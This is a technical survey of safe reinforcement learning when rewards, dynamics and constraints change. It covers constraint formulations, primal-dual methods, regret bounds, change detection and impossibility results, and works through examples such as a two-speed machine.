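# Safe reinforcement learning when rewards change and constraints are uncertain

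## Rewards, constraints and what it means to satisfy them

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the software that steers a robot or runs a heating system, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on costs such as collisions, overheating or harmful text. Much of its theory assumes that the rewards, the limits and the environment stay the same while the agent learns. In practice they often change, or the designer knows them only roughly. The main question is then whether an algorithm can guarantee that the agent keeps within its limits or only does well on average. The answer depends largely on what "keeps within its limits" means, which varies among researchers.

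The usual model of the task is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and these probabilities are called the *dynamics*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which may involve randomness. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, after which the agent may change its policy.

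A *constrained MDP* has a cost c and a limit d besides the reward r. The task is to find the policy that solves

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H] ≤ d,

where H is the number of steps in an episode and E is the average over all the ways an episode could turn out. There may be several costs, each with its own limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared seven ways of writing down a safety constraint and counted this one among the most popular. Expected cost has the same additive form as expected reward, so methods for handling reward carry over to it.

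*Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a house in Wellington, New Zealand, with a heat pump and an electric car. The reward is the negative of the electricity bill and battery wear combined, and the tariff varies over time. One cost measures how far the indoor temperature strays from a comfort band, which narrows when someone is at home. Another measures how much charge the car lacks when the driver leaves. Yuan and colleagues include the tariff and the comfort band in the state, which makes those changes part of a fixed MDP. Driving habits are harder to handle. They shift with the season, the tariff and the household, so a controller that met its limits in training can break them later. An environment is *non-stationary* when its rewards, costs or dynamics change over time in this way.

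### A machine with two speeds

A small constructed example shows what the constraint rules out and what it allows. Each day is one episode with a single decision, whether to run a machine fast or slow. A fast day earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, while a slow day earns 0.4 and incurs no cost. The average cost may be at most 0.3.

If the machine runs fast with probability p, its expected reward is p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.6p and its expected cost is p. Reward rises with p, so the best policy runs the machine fast as often as the cost limit allows, which is 30% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.58.

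This policy has to be random, because the only deterministic policy within the limit is to run slow every day, which earns 0.4. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, note that the best policy of a constrained MDP is usually random, and that the best deterministic one can lose as much as the whole gap between the best and the worst policy. Running slow every day leaves 0.3 of the allowance unused. This slack is called the *feasibility margin*, or Slater margin, and many proofs depend on its size.

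The best policy meets the constraint exactly, but only on average. The machine incurs the full cost of 1 on 30% of days, and never a cost of 0.3. That may be acceptable for wear, energy or money, which add up and average out, but not if a cost of 1 stands for a crash.

### A price on violation

Practitioners often solve constrained MDPs with a *primal-dual method*. The method puts a price λ on each unit of cost, and the agent maximises reward minus priced cost, which is an ordinary problem without constraints. Then the price moves:

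λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises after an episode that went over the limit and falls after one that stayed under it.

On the machine, a fast day is now worth 1 − λ and a slow day 0.4. The agent prefers fast days when λ is below 0.6 and slow days when it is above 0.6. At λ = 0.6, the two are worth the same. Adding λ times the allowance of 0.3 then gives every policy a score of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58, which is also the best value attainable under the constraint. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) establishes that this agreement holds for constrained problems in general.

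Knowing the correct Lagrange multiplier is not enough to find the correct policy. With a multiplier of 0.6, the agent scores the same whether it runs fast always, never, or 30% of the time. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another example, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. With the correct multipliers, every policy scores equally well, including policies that spend too little time in one of the regions.

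The method produces a sequence of switches between policies. With a step size of 0.1, a Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero, and ties resolved by running slow, the machine runs fast for nine days while the multiplier climbs to 0.63. It then repeats a ten-day pattern of three fast days and seven slow ones. The long-run averages are correct, at 0.3 for cost and 0.58 for reward, but the policy on any given day is either "fast" or "slow", never the 30% mixture. An engineer who stopped the algorithm on a fast day and kept that day's policy would have a machine that always runs fast. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that, when some policy has slack in every constraint, the time average meets the limits with probability one and the reward comes close to the optimum. Their proof applies to the whole sequence of switches, not to any single policy taken from it.

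Many engineers instead set a fixed penalty weight in the reward by hand. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, compared penalty weights with constraints on a simulated heat pump in a Brussels house, using two learning algorithms and a conventional model-based controller. At the largest of twelve ordinary weights, the three differed in energy use by at most 2%. Replacing the weight with a constraint raised energy use by 7 to 33% and reduced violations of the comfort band. At least in this building, how the designer stated the requirement mattered more than the algorithm.

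### Guarantees from weak to strong

Let V_k be the expected cost of the policy in episode k. The weakest common guarantee concerns *cumulative violation*, the sum of V_k − d over all episodes. Unused allowance in one episode can cancel excess in another. Theorists usually show that this sum is *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average per episode goes to zero. The machine under price updates easily meets this guarantee, since its cumulative violation reaches 6.3 after nine days and from then on stays between 5.7 and 6.6.

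*Positive violation* is the same sum, but counts only episodes with V_k above d. Each fast day adds 0.7 and slow days subtract nothing, so after 1,009 days the total is 216.3 and still rising by 0.21 a day on average. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) prefer this measure because avoiding a collision today does not undo yesterday's crash. Any upper bound on positive violation is also an upper bound on cumulative violation, but the reverse does not hold.

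For years, proofs for primal-dual methods covered only the version with cancellation. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) traced this gap to the policy's switching, which also appears in experiments. They made the policy settle by adding a small bonus for randomness and a small term that pulls the Lagrange multiplier towards zero. With a weight of 0.01 on both terms, the machine would settle at 30.6% fast days, slightly over the limit, and a smaller weight would bring it closer to the limit. Müller and colleagues proved sublinear positive violation for a method of this type, and *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) improved the growth rate to roughly the square root of the number of episodes. Both results apply only to environments that do not change.

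Even sublinear positive violation allows bad episodes. A total of 100 over 10,000 episodes could come from 1,000 episodes that each exceed the limit by 0.1. *Every-episode satisfaction* rules this out by requiring that, with high probability, V_k is at or below d in every episode, including the early ones. A machine that draws its speed at random each morning, with a 30% chance of fast, meets this requirement. But over a thousand days, this machine and the switching one both run fast about 300 times. The stronger guarantee limits the policy's expected cost before the speed is drawn, and in this example it does not reduce the total cost.

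To limit the cost of individual runs, a constraint has to depend on the distribution of the cost, not only on its mean. A *chance constraint* caps the probability that a run's cost exceeds the limit. A *tail-risk constraint* caps the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 10%. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) defines this average, which is usually called conditional value-at-risk.

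A strict enough limit on an expectation can imply a chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of ever entering a forbidden state is at most the expected number of visits to such states, so keeping the expected number at or below 0.05 keeps the probability at or below 5%. The converse does not hold, because a robot that makes ten visits in one run out of twenty and none in the others also has a 5% probability, but its expected number of visits is 0.5. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar condition that is also sufficient but not equivalent. Such conversions can be very cautious. Yuan and colleagues subtract a safety allowance from the limit on expected cost. With the machine's full range of costs and a 5% failure rate, their formula requires an expected cost of about −1.9, which no policy has. In training, they instead estimate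 the spread of costs from those that actually occur.

*Every-step satisfaction*, the strictest standard, requires that the system never enter a forbidden state. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) points out that methods designed to limit expected total cost can still let the system enter unsafe states. A limit on total cost that must hold in every run is closely related, because the agent can track how much of the limit remains and never exceed that amount. *Saute RL* (2022) uses this approach and describes the requirement as much stronger than limits on the average or on tail risk. Action filters, which override unsafe actions before the system carries them out, also aim at every-step safety.

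For the machine, the standards work out as follows.

| Guarantee | Requirement | Most fast days allowed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative violation | excess over 0.3 is sublinear, with cancellation | 30% in the long run | 0.58 |
| Positive violation | excess over 0.3 is sublinear, without cancellation | 30% in the long run | 0.58 |
| Every-episode satisfaction | expected cost at most 0.3 each day | 30% | 0.58 |
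| Chance constraint | cost exceeds 0.3 with probability at most 5% | 5% | 0.43 |
| Tail-risk constraint | worst 10% of days average at most 0.3 | 3% | 0.418 |
| Every-step satisfaction | the cost never occurs | none | 0.40 |

The order is approximate, because a chance constraint that allows a 40% failure rate would let the machine run fast more often than the plain expected limit does. The numbers in a guarantee therefore matter as much as its type.

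Papers use the term "hard constraint" for different standards. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, use it for positive violation. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, mean that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. Shi and colleagues mean safety at each step, as does Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. Stradi and colleagues apply the term to three goals in one paper: sublinear positive violation, satisfaction in every episode, and positive violation below a fixed constant. The "hard" learners of Liebeskind and colleagues bound only an expected sum. Nothing stricter was possible in their building, because an episode could begin outside the comfort band and the plant had no cooling.

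Papers also differ on when the guarantee begins. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that are safe during training from those that are safe only after learning converges. In an environment that keeps changing, learning may never converge, so the second kind of guarantee may never take effect.

### Regret and feedback

Theorists measure performance by *regret*, the reward lost compared with a benchmark policy. The benchmark for *static regret* is the best single policy in hindsight among those that meet the constraints, while for *dynamic regret* it is the best policy for each episode.

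Suppose fast running earns 1 a day for a hundred days, then nothing for another hundred because demand collapses. The best fixed policy within the limit runs fast 30% of the time throughout and earns 58 + 28 = 86. The dynamic benchmark switches to slow on day 101 and earns 58 + 40 = 98. An agent that follows the fixed policy throughout therefore has a static regret of zero and a dynamic regret of 12. *Optimistic Learning for Communication Networks* (2025) notes that sublinear dynamic regret ensures sublinear static regret. With constraints, this still holds if the fixed policy must meet the limit in every episode. Yu and colleagues use such a policy as their benchmark because, when costs change arbitrarily, the task is impossible against a benchmark that only has to meet the limit on average.

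Dynamic regret is the natural measure for a changing environment, but a learner can keep it low only if the changes are limited. Ding and Lavaei therefore use a variation budget, an upper limit on the summed changes between successive episodes. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses one, for problems without constraints.

Regret is hard to interpret without the constraint violation, because a policy can lower its regret by breaking the constraint. With the original rewards, a machine that always runs fast earns 0.42 a day more than the benchmark of 0.58, so its regret is negative, but it exceeds the cost limit by 0.7 a day.

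Results also depend on how rewards and costs arise. *Stochastic* quantities come from one fixed distribution, so past episodes help predict future ones. *Adversarial* quantities may change arbitrarily from episode to episode, even if no opponent is choosing them. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) covers both cases. Its benchmark uses expected values in the stochastic case and averages over all episodes in the adversarial case. Many papers mix the two. Stradi and colleagues allow adversarial rewards but keep costs stochastic, while Yu and colleagues let both rewards and costs change but keep the dynamics fixed.

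The results also differ in what the agent observes. With *bandit feedback*, it observes rewards and costs only for the states and actions it went through, so a cautious machine that runs slowly all day learns nothing about the cost of running fast. With *full information*, the agent learns all rewards and costs after each episode. Stradi and colleagues work with bandit feedback. Yu and colleagues give a guarantee for a harder kind of change, adversarial costs, but they assume full information about those costs, which makes the problem easier.

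### Change, ignorance and chance

"Uncertainty" here covers three problems that need different remedies. In the first, the cost of a fast day has a fixed average that nobody has measured. Each fast day adds a measurement, and the error in the estimated average shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of measurements. Until the error is small, the agent can use *pessimism*, acting on a deliberately unfavourable estimate.

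If the cost instead rises gradually as the machine ages, old measurements become misleading, and collecting more of them before the next change does not help. The agent has to discard old data or predict future changes. Tomashevskiy uses prediction for simulated driving, where conditions such as traffic density stay fixed within an episode but change between episodes.

Outcomes are still random even when every quantity is known and constant. The machine's daily draw comes up fast 30% of the time, and only a stricter constraint changes that, however much data is collected.

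Yuan and colleagues capture these difficulties in three definitions. Their expectation constraint limits only the average. Their chance constraint accounts for random outcomes but assumes that the travel distribution fitted to the survey is correct. Their *distributionally robust* version requires the chance constraint to hold for every distribution within a set distance of the fitted one. The guarantee lasts only while the true distribution is within that distance, so the distance has to cover both errors in the estimate and later drift in driving habits.

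## Proofs about learning when rewards and dynamics drift

An agent in a changing environment has to decide how much of its past experience still applies. Theorists have mostly studied this question for reward alone, and the proofs about changing constraints build on their methods. All of these proofs assume something about how the environment changes.

### Five models of change

In the simplest model, the rewards and dynamics stay fixed between abrupt switches, which come at times the agent does not know. Theorists call such an environment *piecewise stationary*. The switches may be large, but there must be few of them.

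A second model allows change in every round, where a round is usually one episode, but limits the total. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, measure the change between two rounds by the largest shift in any policy's expected reward. If f_t(π) is the expected reward of policy π in round t, the variation budget B is an upper limit on the sum

max_π |f₂(π) − f₁(π)| + max_π |f₃(π) − f₂(π)| + … + max_π |f_T(π) − f_{T−1}(π)|.

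*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* uses separate budgets for changes in rewards and changes in dynamics. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) applies the idea to continuous control by summing the distances between successive dynamics functions.

Neither model includes the other. If the reward for running the two-speed machine fast drops from 1 to 0 overnight, that is one switch and uses a budget of 1. A steady decline from 1 to 0 over a million rounds uses the same budget but counts as almost a million switches. The budget also does not measure whether a change affects which speed is better. If running slow earns 0.4, a fall in the fast reward from 1 to 0.5 uses more of the budget than a further fall to 0.3, but only the second fall makes running slow the better choice. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral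 Stability Certificates* (2026) therefore treats total drift, changes in the speed of drift and switches of the best policy as separate quantities.

A third model lets rewards change arbitrarily but keeps the dynamics fixed. In *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026), the environment may choose any losses (negative rewards) at the start of an episode. The losses may depend on the learner's algorithm and all that has happened so far, but not on the learner's random draws. A milder version starts from one fixed distribution and limits the total corruption.

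Change may also come from a hidden context, such as the season or the load a robot is carrying. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) points out that one can then describe all the variants as a single fixed environment with a hidden state. Some robot learners infer this context from recent movements. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the stronger assumption that the agent gets a noisy reading of the context after each episode.

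The last model assumes a trend that the agent can extrapolate. Chandak and colleagues require that every policy's performance changes smoothly and that the agent's actions do not cause the change. Tyre wear would violate the second condition if the agent's driving style affected it.

### How long a memory should be

The most direct way to forget old data is a *sliding window*, which keeps the last W observations and drops the rest. Suppose an agent sets the machine's speed every minute for T minutes, and the average reward for running fast drifts. To keep the calculation simple, assume the agent sees what running fast would have earned even when the machine runs slow.

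The agent averages the last W observations. Noise adds an error of about 1/√W, which favours a long window. Drift adds another error, because the older observations describe the machine as it used to be. If the budget B is spread evenly, the reward moves by B/T each minute and by up to WB/T across the window, which favours a short one. Altogether,

error ≈ 1/√W + WB/T.

The two parts are equal when W^(3/2) = T/B, which gives W = (T/B)^(2/3). Each part is then (B/T)^(1/3), so the regret over T minutes is of order B^(1/3)T^(2/3).

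For T = 1,000,000 (about two years) and B = 1, the window is 10,000 minutes, or roughly a week, and the error is near 0.01. With B = 8, the window shrinks to 2,500 minutes and the error rises to about 0.02, so eight times as much drift only doubles the error. A badly chosen window increases the error much more. With B = 1, a window of 100 minutes has a sampling error of 0.1, and an agent that discards no data can have a drift error close to 1 if it relies on its oldest data, or half that if it averages everything.

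Each change affects the average for at most W minutes, so the drift errors add up to at most WB over the whole run, whether the change is gradual or happens in one jump.

Regret cannot be sublinear if the reward keeps drifting at a constant rate, because B then grows in proportion to T and the error stops shrinking. In this calculation, with a drift of eight millionths a minute, the best window stays at 2,500 minutes and the error stays near 0.02, however long the machine runs. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) also conclude, in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, that sublinear regret under gradual change requires the environment to settle down. A method without sublinear regret can still be useful, since an engineer might be content with a constant error of 0.02.

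Windows bring an additional problem in an MDP, because data from different times can combine into a model in which some states seem much harder to reach than they ever were. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, used a window for drifting rewards and dynamics with known budgets, and addressed this problem by allowing a wider range of possible dynamics. This raised the regret bound to order B^(1/4)T^(3/4). With a million rounds and B = 1, that is about 32,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

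*SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which studies agents that operate websites while the sites change, still uses windows. Its appendix bounds the agents' regret for any fixed window and then chooses the best one, which again requires knowing how much the environment will drift. Learners that adapt by reading recent experience from their context, without updating their weights, must similarly decide what to keep. According to the survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), little theory so far applies to them, because most of it assumes that all examples in the context come from one coherent task.

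### What no algorithm can beat

The rate from the window calculation is the best possible. *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives a lower bound of order B^(1/3)T^(2/3). With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) proves one of order (SA)^(1/3)B^(1/3)H^(2/3)T^(2/3). In its hard example, only the dynamics change.

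*Optimistic Policy Optimization is Provably Efficient in Non-stationary MDPs* (2021) outlines such a proof. An opponent cuts the run into segments and sets a new learning problem in each. In a segment of W rounds, an agent cannot reliably distinguish two options whose rewards differ by about 1/√W, so it loses about that much per round. Each new problem also uses about 1/√W of the budget, so the T/W segments together give B = T/W^(3/2). This is the same equation as for the best window, and it leads to the same regret.

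*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) proved the first lower bounds for MDPs with abrupt switches. With N switches in T episodes, every algorithm has a dynamic regret of at least order √(SAH³NT) in some environment. The √(NT) factor arises because learning one fixed problem for T/N episodes incurs regret of about √(T/N), and doing so N times gives a total of about N · √(T/N) = √(NT).

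To prove the full bound, Gerogiannis and colleagues built a tree of choices in which one leaf leads to the rewarding state slightly more often than the others. In some segments another leaf is even better, and the opponent places it where the agent is expected to try least often.

With few switches, this rate is much lower than the drift rate. For example, with ten switches in a million rounds, √(NT) is about 3,200. If each switch has size 1, the budget is 10 and the drift rate is about 21,500.

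### Restarts and tests for change

At fixed intervals, a *periodic restart* erases everything the agent has learned. Between restarts, the agent runs an algorithm designed for a fixed environment, so its total regret is the sum of its regret in each interval. The same tradeoff determines the best interval length and the best window length, and both depend on a budget that the designer rarely knows.

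Restarting at fixed intervals is also wasteful when changes are abrupt, since most restarts happen when nothing has changed. Wei and Luo note that restarts, windows and gradual discounting, all with fixed settings, reach a rate of L^(1/3)T^(2/3) at best, where L is the number of stationary stretches. For L = 10 and a million rounds, that is again about 21,500. To get near 3,200, the agent has to restart when a change occurs.

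Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, requires neither L nor B. It wraps an existing algorithm, which must supply an optimistic estimate of the best available reward in every round.

1. It divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on.
2. In each block it schedules one copy of the algorithm for the whole block and, at random, shorter copies. In a block of 1,024 rounds, for instance, each of the sixteen stretches of 64 rounds typically gets a fresh copy with probability 1/4.
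3. In every round, the shortest copy scheduled for that round chooses the policy and learns from the result. The others pause.
4. MASTER checks whether a copy has earned clearly more than the lowest optimistic estimate in the block, which would mean that some policy has improved. It also checks whether rewards have fallen well short of the estimates, which would mean that conditions have worsened.
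5. If either check finds a change, MASTER discards everything and starts again with a block of one round.

The fresh copies are there to detect improvements. An agent that has long preferred slow running rarely tries fast running, so it would not discover that fast running had become profitable. Short-lived copies detect large changes quickly, and longer-lived ones detect smaller changes.

Wei and Luo derived a regret of order min{√(LT), B^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T}, the best possible rate even for an algorithm that knows L and B. In 2019, specialised algorithms had reached near-optimal rates without knowing L or B for bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options and there are no states. MASTER appeared to extend this to MDPs.

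Two later papers cast doubt on it. In 2024, Gerogiannis and colleagues examined the constants that the rate leaves out. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the differences that MASTER checks cannot exceed 1, but its thresholds contain large logarithmic factors. In a run of a million rounds, even the lower threshold is above 5, so neither check can find a change. Both checks can work only in runs of at least 1.24 billion rounds. The regret bound exceeds T, the worst possible regret, in runs of up to about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds. In shorter runs, MASTER behaves much like a method that restarts at random.

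Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) report an error in the proof of MASTER's bound. MASTER schedules its copies by independent random draws. A central lemma assumes that the block is still running but uses the original probability of each draw. That assumption changes the probabilities, because a block ends when a check finds a change, and this depends on which copies MASTER scheduled. They doubt that the proof can be easily repaired. The bound may still be true, but if they are right, it needs a different proof.

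Their replacement, DARLING, separates detecting changes from learning. At regular intervals, it runs a probing episode with random actions and uses the data only to look for change. It records the rewards and next states for every combination of state, action and step, and applies a statistical test to each record for a shift in its average. If a test finds one, DARLING restarts the learner and clears the records. DARLING's regret matches the new lower bound for MDPs with finitely many states, up to logarithmic factors.

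The theorem requires that switches be far enough apart for the tests to collect data, and that random actions reach every state with some minimum probability. In ten simulated benchmarks of 50,000 episodes, with up to 659 switches on average, DARLING earned more reward than its competitors, including MASTER, and it also did well under gradual drift. These results are encouraging, but almost all of the experiments violated the theorem's conditions, so they do not test its guarantee. Taking random actions would also be hard to justify where some actions are dangerous.

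*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) applies a similar design to bandits, with gains in nine settings. It also assumes that changes are detectable and well separated. Proofs for such methods usually rely on the tests detecting each change with high probability. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) examines what happens when the tests miss some changes.

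Not knowing the budget may also worsen performance. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) studies bandits whose rewards may have little or no noise. When noise is that low, one observation nearly determines an option's current value, but the agent still has to revisit options that may have improved since. Even without noise, a single policy that tries to match every policy tuned to a known budget suffers a loss of order (T/A)^(1/4), where A is the number of options.

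### Forecasting instead of forgetting

Windows, restarts and change tests all react to change after it has happened. If a policy's performance is rising steadily, an average of its recent results underestimates its current performance. Chandak and colleagues instead forecast how a policy will perform next.

Their method first estimates how a candidate policy would have performed in each past episode, using data collected by other policies. To do this, it gives more weight to actions the candidate would have been more likely to take. It then fits a curve through these estimates, extends the curve into the future and adjusts the policy to raise the forecast.

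Suppose policy A would have earned 0.55 in each of the last four episodes, and policy B 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Averaging over a window of any length ranks A higher, because A did better in every episode. A straight line fitted to B's results predicts 0.6 for the next episode, so forecasting ranks B higher. This prediction is a weighted sum of the four results, with weights −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from oldest to newest. Because the oldest result has a negative weight, a poor result in that episode raises the policy's forecast.

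Extrapolation also amplifies noise. If the errors are independent and have equal variance, the variance of this forecast is six times that of a plain average of the four results. If the trend reverses, the forecast is wrong, but a short window soon corrects the error.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a simulated diabetes patient with changing insulin sensitivity, a recommender system with seasonal tastes and a moving target. They compared it with one method that learned only from the newest data and another that weighted all past data equally. On the recommender and target tasks, the performance of both dropped more than that of forecasting as the environment changed faster. On the diabetes task, the basic version of forecasting did about as well as equal weighting because its estimates were too noisy, and only a variant designed to reduce that noise did well. Each algorithm's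 score was the best from a search over 2,000 combinations of settings, which a system learning in use cannot carry out.

The accompanying theorems cover only environments that do not change. In these environments, the basic forecast is correct on average and converges to the true performance. This is reassuring for a designer who wrongly suspects drift, but it does not bound the regret when drift occurs. *Tempo Adaptation* forecasts the environment itself from observations of the context, then searches for a good policy in the predicted environment. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) bases a safety test on forecasts of performance.

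### Arbitrary change

When the dynamics are fixed, existing algorithms reach a static regret of order √T even with arbitrary rewards, as Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*. Dynamic regret is more demanding because the benchmark policy can change between episodes. *Near-Optimal Dynamic Regret for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs* (2024) proves matching upper and lower bounds that, for long runs, grow like √(HK(H + P)) over K episodes of length H, where P measures how much the benchmark policy changes. If the benchmark changes substantially in every episode, P grows linearly with K, and so does the regret.

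Arbitrary changes in the dynamics make learning much harder than changes in rewards alone, because what the agent has learned about where its actions lead may no longer hold. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) reviews the known results for this case. Sublinear regret is computationally hard to achieve even when the agent sees everything after each episode. Against benchmark policies that may use the whole history of an episode, the best possible regret is of order √((SA)^H K). This is sublinear in the number of episodes K, but with ten states (S), two actions (A) and ten steps per episode (H), (SA)^H is about 10¹³, and the bound is uninformative until the agent has completed around a hundred billion episodes.

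Jin and colleagues therefore prove a guarantee that weakens gradually as corruption increases. Their regret bound is of order √T + C, where C is the total corruption of the dynamics. A few corrupted episodes add little to the bound, but if corruption averages 1% of the maximum per episode, both C and the bound grow in proportion to T.

### The cost of computing an update

An agent that knows exactly what has changed still has to work out a new policy. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) studied how long this takes after a minimal change, in which one action in one state becomes slightly more likely to lead to one state and less likely to lead to another.

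In the worst case, keeping even an approximate value of the best policy up to date takes time of order (SAH)^(1−o(1)) per change, averaged over a long sequence of changes. This is almost proportional to SAH, the number of combinations of state, action and step, which is a billion for a million states, ten actions and a hundred steps. The result assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that implies P ≠ NP. The proof encodes a hard problem about sets as an MDP, so a fast update method would solve the set problem faster than the hypothesis allows.

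Handling a new action takes much less computation. Finding an approximate solution then takes time that depends on H and the accuracy but not on the number of states, because a new action can never lower a state's value, and the algorithm can ignore small increases. Changing an existing action can raise or lower values.

Papadimitriou and Peng conclude that restarting may be better than updating, which is a computational argument for the restart methods. Their result concerns the worst case and MDPs stored as explicit tables. They conjecture that a similar result holds when a learner approximates values with a function, as in deep reinforcement learning.

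## Proofs of what no algorithm can achieve when constraints change

With fixed dynamics, an agent can reach a static regret of order √T even if the rewards change arbitrarily. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that when the costs change arbitrarily, no algorithm can keep both regret and constraint violation sublinear if the benchmark is the best policy that meets the constraint on average. Theorists have since avoided this result by either guaranteeing only a fraction of the best reward or comparing the agent with a less ambitious policy.

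### A game of bold and cautious moves

In each round of the game, a learner picks a row of the table below while an opponent picks a column. The names are only labels.

| | Mild round | Harsh round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty 1 |
| Cautious | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

The learner's goal is a high average reward, and its long-run average penalty must be at or below 0. Acting boldly always earns more reward, but in a harsh round it adds a penalty of 1, which the learner must offset in another round. The game is a constrained MDP with one state and one step per episode, so any impossibility result for it also applies to constrained MDPs in general.

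Suppose a fraction q of the rounds are harsh and a fixed policy is bold with probability α. Its average reward is α − (1 − α)q and its average penalty is 2αq − 1. Both rise with α, so the best policy in hindsight uses the largest α that keeps the average penalty at or below 0. If at most half of the rounds are harsh, that policy is always bold and earns an average reward of 1. If more than half are harsh, the best α is 1/(2q) and the average reward is 1/2 + 1/(2q) − q, which falls to 0 when every round is harsh.

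The opponent can prevent the learner from matching this hindsight reward. It plays harsh rounds until the learner's overall share of bold moves is 3/4 or less. It then plays the same number of mild rounds and starts again.

Each harsh stretch must end if the learner respects the constraint. A learner that stayed above 3/4 would face harsh rounds forever, and its average penalty would approach at least 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2.

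Suppose a cycle ends at round 1,000. Half of all rounds were harsh, so the hindsight policy would have earned 1,000. The last harsh stretch ended at round 500 or later, because the mild stretch after it cannot be longer than everything before it. If it ended at round 500, the learner had made at most 375 bold moves by then and could add at most 500 more, for a total of 875. If it ended at round 800, the limit is 600 + 200 = 800. Cautious moves earn nothing, so the learner's average reward is at most 7/8. The same bound holds at the end of every cycle, and the cycles never stop, so the regret at those moments is always at least an eighth of the number of rounds, which is not sublinear.

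A different opponent can hold the learner's average reward down to 1/2. It plays 1,000 harsh rounds followed by 1,000 mild ones. The hindsight policy is bold in every round. It builds up a total penalty of 1,000, offsets it in the mild rounds and earns 2,000. A learner that must be within the limit after the harsh rounds, in case they continue, can be bold in only half of them. Its rewards of 1 and −1 cancel in those rounds, and it then earns 1,000 in the mild ones. Knowing the opponent's plan would not help if the learner still had to be within the limit when the harsh rounds end.

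Mannor and colleagues proved that the highest reward a learner can guarantee in this game is 1 − q, and gave a strategy that achieves it using *calibrated* forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated if about 70% of the rounds given a 70% chance of being harsh turn out to be harsh, and likewise for every other percentage. The learner plays the best policy for each forecast, so within each group of rounds that share a forecast, it meets the constraint and earns the hindsight reward. If the forecasts are 0% in half the rounds and 100% in the other half, the learner earns 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, for an average of 1/2.

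### What the proof rules out

A learner that is always cautious meets the constraint, with an average penalty of −1 whatever the opponent does. The proof shows only that no learner can both respect the constraint at every length of run and match the hindsight reward.

The proof depends on its benchmark, the hindsight policy, which exceeds the limit in every harsh round of the game and makes up for it in the mild ones. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, argue that a constraint on the long-term average has little meaning when costs are adversarial, because a policy that is safe on average can be unsafe in individual episodes. This is a good reason to drop the benchmark when the constraint limits collisions, but not when it limits a budget that a manager may want to overspend one month and make up the next.

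The penalty must also depend on both the learner's move and the opponent's. If it depends on the learner's move alone, the hindsight reward is attainable, which is why a learner can handle arbitrary rewards when the penalty function is fixed. Many practical penalties depend on both moves. Mannor and colleagues consider a controller that puts a computer's processor to sleep to save power. The controller incurs a penalty when an interrupt arrives during sleep, so the penalty depends on the controller's timing and the user's behaviour.

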